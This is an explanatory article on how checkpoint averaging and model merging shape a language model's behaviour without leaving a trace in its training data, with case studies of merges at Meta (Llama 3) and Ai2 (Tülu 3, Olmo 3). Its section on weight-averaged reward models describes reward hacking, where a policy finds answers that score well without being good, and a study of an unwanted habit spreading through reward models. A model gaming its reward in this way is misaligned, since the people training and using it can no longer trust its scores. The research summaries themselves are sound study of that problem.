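# Checkpoint averaging and model merging as undisclosed influences on a language model's values

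## How averaging model weights works, and why a dataset does not record it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Model merging is any method of combining the weights of two or more models with the same architecture into one model. The simplest method is weight averaging, which sets each weight in the new model to a weighted mean of the corresponding weights in the original models. The merged model is the same size as each original, takes no more computation to run, and can be made without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey from the Chinese company Tencent, counts merging among the mainstream techniques of language-model development.

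Some developers publish a model's training data, and a reader who wants to know where the model's values come from can search that data for the origins of a habit such as refusing medical questions or agreeing with the user. But a merge happens after the models that go into it have been trained, so it leaves no trace in the data. Developers do not always describe it elsewhere either. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) observed that the makers of DeepSeek and Llama 3 had both indicated that they merge models, but that neither had published the details.

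### Training stages and terms

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as preferred. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model that grades answers.

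Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during all of these stages, and a merge can use any of them. The models that go into a merge are its parents, and each parent's share is its merge coefficient, written w, or λ where one number is enough. A merge recipe consists of the list of parents, the merging rule, the coefficients and how the developer chose them. A disposition is a stable, measurable tendency in behaviour, such as how often a model refuses, flatters or gives harmful advice.

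If θ₁ to θₖ stand for the complete lists of weights of k parents, their weighted average is

θ_avg = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1.

With two parents this becomes (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the merged model moves along a straight line from the first parent to the second.

### Four kinds of merge

Merges fall into four kinds, according to how the parent models differ. A developer can merge checkpoints from one training run; models from separate runs on the same data, with different random seeds or settings; models trained on different data or towards different goals; or a model and an earlier version of itself. *Model Merging*, a 2025 tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses the same division except for the last kind, which is listed separately here because one parent descends from the other.

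Averaging weights along a single training run is the oldest approach. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to Ruppert and Polyak, who around 1990 averaged the successive positions of an optimizer to cancel noise. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues brought it into modern deep learning as stochastic weight averaging in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They kept the learning rate (the size of each training step) high or cycled it, so that the weights kept moving around a region of good solutions without settling in its middle. They then averaged the checkpoints, which gave weights nearer the middle. Compared with ordinary training, the averaged model's error was often slightly higher on the training data, but it was lower on new data. Li and colleagues applied the same idea to pretraining at ByteDance, where averaging the checkpoints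 of a model with 100 billion parameters raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6. Averaging can also replace part of the training schedule, and *WSM* (2025) shows how to choose averaging coefficients that approximate a gradual lowering of the learning rate.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, extended averaging to separate fine-tuning runs. The usual practice was to fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. They instead averaged several fine-tuned versions of the same starting model and called the result a model soup. A uniform soup includes every version. For a greedy soup, the developer ranks the versions by accuracy on held-out data, then adds them one at a time, keeping each only if the accuracy of the average does not fall.

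Merging models trained on different data became popular with Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They worked with task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from, so it contains everything that fine-tuning changed. When they added the task vectors of two image-classification models to the common starting point, the single resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists. (Such a merge is still not the model that training on the pooled data would give.)

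Averaging a model with an earlier version of itself partly undoes the weight changes made in between. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) averages a safety-trained model with a version later fine-tuned from it for a particular task, to try to keep both the safety and the new skill. In the formula, θ₁ is then the safety-trained model, θ₂ is the fine-tuned version, and the average equals θ₁ plus a fraction λ of the change from θ₁ to θ₂.

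### Task vectors, SLERP, TIES and DARE

The task-vector form of a merge is

θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ), where τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

and θ₀ is the common starting model. With λ = 1/k this is exactly the simple average of the parents. Other values lead elsewhere. With two parents and λ = 1 the result is θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀, which lies outside the line between them, and a negative λ subtracts what fine-tuning added.

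SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) is one of three refinements that turn up often in merge recipes. It moves along an arc instead of a straight line because, according to *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024), a straight average of two lists of weights that point in nearly opposite directions comes out too small. When the lists point almost the same way, SLERP and plain averaging coincide. A recipe that lists only "SLERP" is ambiguous, because *SimMerge* (2026) applies it to the weights themselves, while *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) applies it to the task vectors, where the angles can be much wider.

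TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), handles parents that change the same weight in opposite directions. It first resets the small changes in each task vector to zero, typically keeping the largest 20%. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total change and averages only the changes with that sign. If one parent raised a weight by 4 units and another lowered it by 2, plain averaging raises it by 1 and TIES raises it by 4. Merging one set of fine-tuned T5-large language models produced a model that scored 59.6 with plain averaging and 74.4 with TIES.

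DARE, described in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), deletes a random share p of the changes in each task vector before a merge and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected total the same. The paper reports that 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes could be deleted with little loss of ability, partly because supervised fine-tuning rarely changes a weight by more than 0.002. Because the deletion is random, a complete DARE recipe must include the random seed.

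### Why averaging works at all

Averaging the weights of two working networks does not obviously produce another working network. The order of the units within each layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. So if two networks are trained separately from scratch, the unit in position five of one generally has nothing to do with the unit in position five of the other. Song and Zheng explain that averaging such networks mixes unrelated features.

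Sharing the early part of training removes this problem. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for a number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two finished networks' weights. They defined the error barrier as the highest error on that line minus the mean error of its two ends, and treated a barrier below two percentage points as no barrier. Two networks with no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity. When the copies were made at the very start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network but the smallest. When they were made after 3% of training for the small ResNet-20, or 20% for the larger ResNet-50,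 there was no barrier.

Fine-tuned language models share far more than that, namely all of pretraining. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, a 2020 paper, reported no barrier in general between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some points on the line between them did slightly better than either model. Song and Zheng show that the loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) of an equal average exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so this maximum is small.

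This does not always hold. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between versions fine-tuned with high learning rates. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found them under more ordinary conditions in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They fine-tuned text classifiers on standard language tasks, and the models for each task fell into clusters, with no barriers within a cluster and large ones between some pairs from different clusters. Specially built diagnostic tests showed that the clusters corresponded to different strategies for generalizing beyond the training examples. All the models for a task were trained on the same dataset, so the dataset did not determine which strategy a given run would learn.

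### Why a disposition need not average with the weights

Linear mode connectivity concerns only loss, so it does not guarantee that other properties, such as how often a model refuses, also change smoothly from one parent to the other. A short calculation shows how they can fail to do so.

Let m be any measure of a model: its loss, its refusal rate, its score on a test for flattery. Let dᵢ be the difference between parent i and the average, dᵢ = θᵢ − θ_avg. Close to the average, the value for each parent is roughly

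m(θᵢ) ≈ m(θ_avg) + g′dᵢ + ½ dᵢ′H dᵢ,

where g is the slope of m at the average and H its curvature (the matrix of second derivatives). Now take the weighted mean over all parents. The slope term disappears, because the weighted differences from an average add up to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

m(θ_avg) ≈ Σ wᵢ m(θᵢ) − ½ Σ wᵢ dᵢ′H dᵢ.

The merged model's score is therefore the weighted mean of its parents' scores, minus a correction for curvature. When m is the loss and the parents lie in one bowl-shaped region, H is positive and the merged model has a lower loss than the weighted mean of its parents' losses. Li and colleagues give a version of this argument for pretraining checkpoints. Under their assumptions, merging gives this improvement whenever the checkpoints differ at all. They stress that merging works when the checkpoints deviate from the best solution in opposing directions,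 but such deviations only make the gain larger.

For a disposition such as the refusal rate, the correction can be positive or negative, because nothing pushes that rate towards a minimum the way training pushes the loss.

Suppose two parent models receive the same borderline request. One has refusal log-odds of +3 and the other has −1, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying. The first model therefore refuses 95% of the time and the second 27%. If averaging the weights also averaged the log-odds exactly, an equal merge would have log-odds of +1 and refuse 73% of the time. Averaging the two refusal rates would instead give 61%.

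| Share of the cautious parent | Refusal rate if log-odds average | Refusal rate if rates averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 27% |
| 25% | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | 73% | 61% |
| 75% | 88% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

When applied to the refusal rate, the curvature formula gets the direction right but overshoots, giving 79%. The formula is an approximation for parents that are close together, and these two parents are not close.

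It is reasonable to suppose that log-odds roughly average in some settings. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors to a model produces internal features close to the sum of those each vector produces alone. Wortsman and colleagues compared soups with ensembles, which run all the parents and average their raw output scores. The two had similar accuracy at moderate learning rates, but ensembles improved calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and soups did not have the same effect.

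Other measurements depart from the straight line. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) followed the line from a small decision-making model's released weights to its fine-tuned version. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and the halfway model scored 6.9 points above the midpoint of those figures, so most of the gain came in the first half. Calibration error was 4.0% at the fine-tuned end but ranged from 2.9% to 31.2% in between. A merge coefficient that gives good accuracy can therefore give poor calibration.

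Safety can change even more abruptly. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of safety-trained chat models step by step away from their released values. The models stayed safe up to a certain distance, then lost their safety almost all at once. This is only indirect evidence about merges, because most directions in weight space do not lead to another sensible model, but it is a reason not to assume that safety changes gradually. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) replaced parts of a model without safety training with the corresponding parts of its safety-trained counterpart, and found that adding more safety-trained parts sometimes made the model refuse fewer malicious prompts.

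The same kind of merge can show smooth loss and abrupt changes in behaviour. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that a model that answers directly and one that reasons at length first, both from the same base, have linear mode connectivity, so the models between them work properly. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports something like a phase transition in reasoning as the coefficient changed in merges of such pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. None of the merged models in these research experiments was a developer's released assistant.

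### One data record, many models

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one parent on dataset D₁ and another on dataset D₂, merges them, and publishes both datasets. Every value of λ gives a different model, but the published data is the same for all of them. If training on D₁ made one parent cautious and training on D₂ made the other compliant, the refusal rate in the example above ranges from 27% to 95% as λ varies, with no change to the training data. The parents and coefficient can't be identified from the released weights alone, because countless combinations have the same average.

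Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on highly toxic online comments. Of the original model's output, 4.8% was toxic. Adding the full task vector, which gives the fine-tuned model, raised the figure to 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of the vector lowered it to 0.8%, with little effect on the model's general ability to predict text. The subtracted version is less toxic than the original, but a reader who had only the dataset would guess that it was more toxic.

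Which models are averaged matters even when all of them were fine-tuned on the same data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. An average of five selected versions, called the greedy soup, reached 81.0% accuracy, against 80.0% for the uniform soup, which averaged all 72. On five variants of the test with unfamiliar kinds of images, the uniform soup did better, with 51.5% against 50.8%. Which soup is better therefore depends on what the developer chooses to optimize, and ImageNet does not record that choice.

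A developer's dataset can even leave out some of the data that influenced the model. In another experiment, Ilharco and colleagues searched for compatible models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and found 427 candidates. They tried adding each candidate's task vector to their own fine-tuned models and kept whichever helped most on held-out data. A model made this way is influenced by someone else's training data, which the developer may never have seen.

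Even without merging, a dataset does not fully determine a model. Random seeds, learning rates and the order of examples also matter, and developers seldom publish all of them. Among the same 72 versions of CLIP, the best and the second best differed by half a point on ImageNet and by four points on the unfamiliar images, with no merging involved. Merging differs from a random seed in practice because a developer can try dozens of coefficients without training anything, then choose among the results by some score. The chosen model also has dispositions that the score does not measure.

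The choice of coefficients matters less when the parents behave alike in some respect and lie close together, because the weighted mean is then nearly the same for every set of coefficients and the curvature correction is small. Li and colleagues compared three ways of weighting pretraining checkpoints and found that the differences faded as training went on and the weights settled. *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on two public models, SmolLM3-3B and OpenEuroLLM-Prelude-9B, in which the same saved checkpoints were merged twice with only the coefficients changed. For checkpoints from a short stretch of training, the typical difference was about a third of a point. For long stretches, the differences in mathematics were 9 to 11 points for SmolLM3 and 33 to 36 for Prelude, where one set of coefficients produced a model that partly failed to generate proper answers.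 All fifteen tasks in that comparison test capabilities, so it is unknown whether refusals or flattery would be equally sensitive.

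## Llama 3: averaging at every post-training stage, reported in one sentence

In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download under Meta's licence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's long technical report on the training, covers model averaging in a one-sentence subsection. At each reward-model, SFT and DPO stage, Meta averaged "models obtained from experiments using various versions of data or hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning rate).

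So merging was a routine part of Llama 3's post-training, and some parents may have been trained on different data. Meta gives no other details for the text models, such as how many parents went into each average, what coefficients they had, or how Meta chose which experiments to include. Meta tested the finished models for harmful answers and needless refusals, but published no comparison of an averaged text model with its parents on any measure.

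Taken literally, the sentence implies 18 averages, because post-training ran for six rounds and each round had a reward model, an SFT stage and a DPO stage. Meta also made the base model by averaging checkpoints, which it saved during the last 40 million tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or part of a word), while the learning rate fell to zero.

Meta disclosed more about how it used averaging in an experimental add-on that lets Llama 3 interpret images. The developers trained many versions with different subsets of the data and different settings, ranked them by performance and averaged the top K. They chose K by testing the averages, which consistently beat the best single version. Meta had not released this add-on, and nothing in the report indicates that it used the same selection rule for the text models.

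### What Meta disclosed about the data

Meta published much more about its post-training data than about its merges. The human preference comparisons were 82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% multilingual. The SFT examples were 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, 15% code and 8% exam-style questions, with small shares of multilingual and very long examples. Meta also gives the average length of the conversations in each category, but it did not release the data itself. Someone trying to explain why Llama 3 refuses a certain request lacks both the merge recipe and the training examples, and the examples would probably help more.

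Averaging also makes these percentages harder to interpret. They describe the final data mix, and if the models that were averaged were trained on different versions of the data, one set of percentages cannot describe them all.

The SFT percentages also cover only the helpfulness data, not the safety data. Meta tried many ratios of safety examples to helpfulness examples. For each ratio, it measured the violation rate (how often answers break a safety policy) and the false refusal rate (how often the model declines a harmless request). It settled on different safety mixes for different model sizes. It is unknown whether models from these experiments went into the averages. If they did, the merge coefficients helped set the balance between the two rates.

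### Two indirect routes to the model's values

Averaging SFT or DPO models changes the chat model directly. In a pipeline like Llama 3's, averaging can also affect the chat model through its training data, in two ways.

One is through the reward model. For each prompt in a large collection, Meta had a chat model write between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. This is called rejection sampling, and the winning answers became SFT examples. Meta also used reward scores to filter the SFT data, counting the top quarter as high quality. (The DPO pairs came from human annotators, so the reward model had no direct part in choosing them.)

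Suppose one reward model scores a cautious answer to a prompt 2.0 and a direct answer 1.0, while another scores them 0.5 and 1.2. If averaging the weights roughly averages the scores, an equal merge gives 1.25 and 1.10, and the cautious answer goes into the training data. With 60% of the weight on the second reward model, the scores are 1.10 and 1.12, and the direct answer goes in instead. Over many prompts, such switches would change what the chat model learns to imitate.

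The other route is through the model that generates the answers, usually the best checkpoint from the previous round or the best one for a particular skill. Meta averaged models at every stage, so that checkpoint may well have been an average. This is an inference, because the report does not identify any of these checkpoints as averages. Some answers to coding prompts came from a separate code specialist model.

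If the inference is right, a merge leaves a misleading trace in the training data. Suppose a merge in round three made the model more cautious. Its cautious answers would then become training examples for round four. Someone reading those examples would correctly conclude that the model had learned caution from them, but wouldn't learn that the caution originally came from a merge coefficient. A merge in the last round would leave no such trace, because no training data came after it.

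Meta's developers noticed early on that the model-written data had too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, and they wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. This kind of cleaning depends on someone noticing the habit first.

### Weight-averaged reward models

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so a model trained to maximize its score may find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Six months before Meta's report, *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed weight-averaged reward models as a remedy. The paper came from Google DeepMind, and Meta does not cite it where it describes its averaging, so it is evidence about what averaging reward models can do, but little evidence about why Meta did it.

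The method starts from one pretrained model and trains several reward models on the same preference data. The runs differ in example order, settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes the SFT checkpoint they start from. The final reward model is the equal average of these reward models. Ramé and colleagues tested this on text summarization. A model trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a model trained with the best single one. The same AI labeller that produced the training preferences judged the comparisons, so the figure measures agreement with that labeller and only indirectly with people. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise peak quality.

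The paper also offers a theory of why averaging weights can work better than averaging scores. In a simplified two-layer network, each training run learns to use a given feature of the text with some probability p. The feature counts in proportion to p when the scores of many such networks are averaged, but in proportion to p² when their weights are averaged, because weight averaging dilutes it in both layers. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts three times as much as one that 30% learn under score averaging, and nine times as much under weight averaging. So weight averaging favours what nearly all runs learn and suppresses what only a few do. In line with this, when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

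That helps when the rarer features are noise. But they may also reflect the preferences of a minority of annotators, which only some runs pick up, and averaging would then suppress those preferences too. Ramé and colleagues say that inconsistent labels can come from differences of opinion, but their experiment used an AI labeller and random label swaps, so it could not test for this. They also suggest training reward models on labels from different groups of people and merging them in unequal shares to produce personalized models. Whoever set the shares would then be openly choosing how much weight to give each group's values.

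A bias that all the reward models share survives averaging. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of reward models that all favour long summaries. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) later tested the method on a chat model built so that its better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant verbal habit. The preference data therefore rewarded the habit along with the quality. Reinforcement learning with an averaged reward model spread the habit to practically every answer, faster than with the two other protective methods tested, though it also improved the answers the most. The reward models had presumably all learned to favour the habit, so averaging them would not remove it.

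The same paper is also relevant to the second indirect route. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary chat models, which lacked the built-in link between habit and quality, using reward models fitted to the skewed preference data. The habit rose from 10% to 21% of answers in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. A trait can therefore pass from one model's answers into a different model through preference data. The experiment did not involve merged chat models, and it is not yet known whether the effect arises in ordinary training.

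### Merging at Meta since Llama 3

Two Meta papers from November 2025 give much more detail about merging. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang et al., 2025) describes a released model with one billion parameters, designed for phones and wearable devices. Late in pretraining, the developers copied the model, trained each copy on a single domain for 500 steps, and merged the copies with unequal coefficients. The merged model averaged 56.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the best of the four single-domain copies and 53.6 for the model they all started from.

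Huber and colleagues published the scores of every parent, which Meta had not done for Llama 3, but not the coefficients. Their merge formula also divides by the number of specialists, even though the coefficients already add up to 1. Followed literally with four specialists, it would shrink every weight to a quarter of its proper size. This is presumably a mistake, but anyone reproducing the merge has to guess.

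The benchmarks in that comparison test knowledge, reasoning and retrieval from long texts, so they do not show whether the merge changed any disposition. Instruction tuning and safety training came afterwards and may have overridden any such change. In Llama 3's post-training, by contrast, the averages included the DPO models, which were trained last in each round.

The other paper, *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025), introduces Soup Of Category Experts (SoCE), a method for choosing a merge. The paper appeared sixteen months after the Llama 3 report, and there is no sign that Meta used the method for Llama 3, but it documents in full a kind of choice that the Llama 3 report leaves out.

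SoCE relies on the fact that a benchmark usually has several categories, and that a model good at one may be poor at another. The main test case was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use software tools. Across the models on the leaderboard, scores in the various categories of multi-turn conversation correlate at 0.96 to 0.98. The correlation between basic multi-turn conversations and requests collected from real users is only 0.07. The method has four steps:

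1. Calculate the correlation between every two categories across models, and keep the categories that correlate only weakly with at least one other.
2. For each of these categories, pick the candidate model with the highest score, called the expert.
3. Try every set of coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, as well as equal shares, and keep the set whose merged model scores best across all the categories.
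4. Average the experts with those coefficients.

With three experts, step 3 means testing 37 merged models. Maiti and colleagues compared the result with the best single parent and with two equal-weight averages, one of all the candidates and the other of only the chosen experts.

| Benchmark | Best parent | Equal average, all candidates | Equal average, experts only | SoCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
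| Tool use, 70-billion-parameter models | 78.6 | 68.3 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| Tool use, 8-billion-parameter models | 72.4 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 50.9 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 51.7 |
| Very long documents | 27.4 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 28.0 |

The choice of parents and coefficients clearly matters, since the same four large models score 68.3 or 80.7 on tool use depending on how they are merged. But the gains over the best parent are modest, and they may be somewhat inflated because, for tool use and mathematics, Maiti and colleagues chose the parents by their scores on the benchmark itself, without a separate development set.

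The gain was smallest in the case that most resembles Llama 3. For the long-document test, the researchers merged five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had trained on variations of one data mix. The five versions were about equally good, and merging them added half a point.

The best merge of the large tool-use models weighted xLAM-2 at 50%, watt-tool at 30% and CoALM at 20%. CoALM had the lowest overall score of the four candidates, 54.5, while the one left out scored 62.3. A merge can therefore include a model because it is the best at one thing, and all of that model's other tendencies are merged in too.

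The merged model differs from a simple blend of its parents. It scored more than eight points above the weighted mean of their three scores, which is 72.2, and it solved 32 of the 380 tasks that all three had failed.

### What happens to dispositions that the benchmark does not measure

Searching for the best coefficients by benchmark score is a form of optimization outside the data. The practice is current. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), for instance, justifies its choice of an equal average by citing that average's scores on tests of practical tasks.

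Such a search unintentionally pushes a disposition up or down if the disposition is correlated with the benchmark score among the candidate merges. Without a correlation, the search doesn't push it in either direction, and the winning model's refusal rate, for example, could lie anywhere in the candidates' range.

Roughly, the best of 37 independent candidates will on average score 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If refusal rates have a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the winner's refusal rate will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations (0.3 × 2.1) above the mean. With a correlation of −0.3, it will be that much below. The effect would be smaller in a real search, because similar coefficients produce similar models, so the 37 candidates are far from independent.

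Measured qualities are sometimes linked to unmeasured dispositions. Hahm and colleagues cite research that found a political bias in reward models trained on preferences for truthful statements. A tool-use benchmark might similarly favour models that act on a request without hesitating. In this case, one group of questions on the Berkeley leaderboard partly offset any such effect by testing whether a model refrains from using a tool when no suitable one is available.

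Maiti and colleagues checked for side effects by testing 8-billion-parameter models chosen for tool use on three other benchmarks: HellaSwag (common sense), IFEval (following instructions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning). They found no major losses, but they did not test refusals, flattery, harmful advice or any other disposition related to values.

Even so, their figures show how much soups can vary outside the benchmark used for selection. They report two soups, which scored 76.5 and 76.2 on tool use. A developer selecting by tool use would have regarded them as practically equal, but they scored 63.1 and 58.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, which tests difficult reasoning. The parents' scores on that benchmark ranged from 36.5 to 63.1, which left plenty of room for the soups to differ. Two merges with nearly the same benchmark score could differ in refusals in the same way if their parents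 did, but the paper has no data on this.

Maiti and colleagues advise against merging unaligned or "uncensored" models with aligned ones, because the merged model may inherit the risks. This advice doesn't cover differences among aligned models, which can vary widely in how often they refuse. They also recommend that anyone who releases a merged model describe the merging procedure in detail.

A more direct safeguard would be to include refusals in the search. Step 3 already requires testing every candidate merge, so a developer could add a set of harmful and borderline requests as another category, with some extra testing. But SoCE picks the merge with the highest total score, so a gain in tool use could offset a loss in safety. To prevent that, the developer would need to set a minimum safety score and discard any merge below it.

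## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: model soups where the training data is public

Meta published neither the merge recipes nor the training data for Llama 3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, releases the training data and code for its models along with the weights. In nearly all of Ai2's soups, the parents were trained on the same data mix and differed in something else, such as the random seed or the learning rate, so the content of the dataset can't explain differences in how those parents behave.

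### Tülu 3: a soup that Ai2 tested and did not use

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants using SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Meta made those base models by averaging checkpoints, so even an unmerged Tülu 3 model descends from a merge. Ai2 repeated the SFT stage with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and in fine-tuning it mainly determines the order of the training examples. Ai2 then averaged some of the resulting models and reported the best soup at each model size. Each score is the mean of twelve tests.

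| SFT model | Seed 42 (default) | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1011 | Best soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 59.9 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.2 (seeds 42 and 123) |
| 70 billion parameters | 71.8 | 70.0 | 72.6 | – | – | 72.5 (seeds 123 and 456) |

The soups beat the default seed by 0.3 and 0.7 points. One soup scored 0.1 points higher than the best single seed, and the other scored 0.1 points lower. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the best soup does not always beat the best run, and they released the best single SFT run at each size. Judging by the scores, those were seeds 123 and 456.

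The larger soup is odd because it combines the worst seed with the best. It scored far above the mean of those two seeds' scores, 71.3, but only matched the better seed. The word "best" also implies that Ai2 compared several soups. Three seeds allow four different equal-share soups and five seeds allow 26, but the paper does not list the ones that scored lower.

Ai2 decided against a soup but still had to choose a seed. At 70 billion parameters, that choice mattered more than merging did, with 2.6 points between the best seed and the worst. Ai2 would have published the same SFT data whichever of these runs it released, so the data doesn't record the choice. It doesn't record the choice of chat template either, which is the fixed markup that separates a user's turns from the model's. On an earlier version of the data mix, five templates gave averages between 51.6 and 53.0, a much wider spread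 than that of the five seeds at 8 billion parameters.

These figures are averages over twelve tests, so they can obscure differences in a model's values. Safety is one of the twelve, and its score is the mean of six smaller tests. If two seeds differed by 12 points on safety and matched on everything else, their averages would differ by one point, and small changes in a few other tests could offset even that. The two released SFT models scored 93.1 and 94.4 on safety. Lambert and colleagues give no safety scores for the other seeds or for the soups.

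The missing numbers also make Ai2's data experiments harder to interpret. When the team removed the safety examples from the 8-billion-parameter model's SFT data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But when they removed WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, the safety score rose to 95.2. Even though every training example is public, we can't tell without the spread between seeds whether the chat data made the model slightly less safe or another seed would have produced the same rise.

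### Olmo 2 and Olmo 3: soups before post-training

Ai2 has made substantial use of soups in its Olmo models, which it trains from scratch. It uses them mostly at midtraining, a short stage after the main pretraining in which the model trains on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix with extra mathematics, code and question answering.

For Olmo 2, Ai2 ran midtraining several times from the same pretrained checkpoint and averaged the resulting "parent" models into a "soup". *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the parents' scores at two sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the three parents scored between 40.4 and 41.4 in mathematics, and their soup scored 41.7. At 32 billion, there were four parents, one of which trained on three times as many tokens as the others. They scored between 51.5 and 51.9 in mathematics, and their soup scored 53.9. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,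 one of these four parents scored higher than the soup, with 75.5 against 75.0. Ai2 also published all four parents of a 13-billion-parameter soup, each with its seed and training configuration, so anyone can rebuild that merge or try a different one.

The practice became more selective with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained the 32-billion-parameter model twice, with different seeds, on 100 billion tokens each time. They kept the average of the two resulting models because it beat both of them in every group of tests below.

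| Olmo 3 32B after midtraining | First run | Second run | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.8 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Code | 38.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 74.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Other questions, multiple choice | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Questions with free answers | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

(The accompanying text puts the gains in mathematics at 2.9 and 1.6 points. The second figure does not fit the published scores, which give 4.3.)

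Early trials with the 7-billion-parameter model showed no similar gain, so that model comes from a single midtraining run. Anyone who compares the behaviour of the two sizes of Olmo 3 is therefore also comparing a merged model with an unmerged one.

Ai2 then trained the larger model to handle long documents. This stage used a single training run, and Ai2 averaged its last three checkpoints, from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921. The published results cover only the average, so the effect of this merge is unknown. The stage as a whole lowered the mathematics score from 69.7 to 61.4, which is more than the midtraining soup had added.

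The choice of data affects scores more than souping does, though souping adds a few points on top. In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues left mathematics, code and worked reasoning out of the midtraining mix, and the model scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 with the final mix.

None of these tests measures a disposition, and it is debatable whether a base model has any worth measuring. But some of an assistant's habits can start to form during midtraining, before SFT begins, because Ai2 deliberately includes instructions with answers, and reasoning written by other companies' models, to prepare the model for post-training.

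### The merge behind Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think is the version that reasons at length before it answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 ran SFT on about 2.25 million examples with four different learning rates. The team picked the most promising checkpoints by their benchmark scores, asked each one a series of informal "vibe-test" questions, and finally tried merging. The SFT checkpoint that went on to the next stage is a linearly weighted merge of two checkpoints, one trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 and the other at half that, made with the public tool mergekit. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with a single learning rate and lists no merge for it.

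In the vibe test, people judged a model by the impression its answers made, so they were presumably judging dispositions such as tone, frankness and willingness to help, as well as correctness. If so, their personal taste helped decide which runs could be merged, and someone with the complete dataset couldn't learn this from it.

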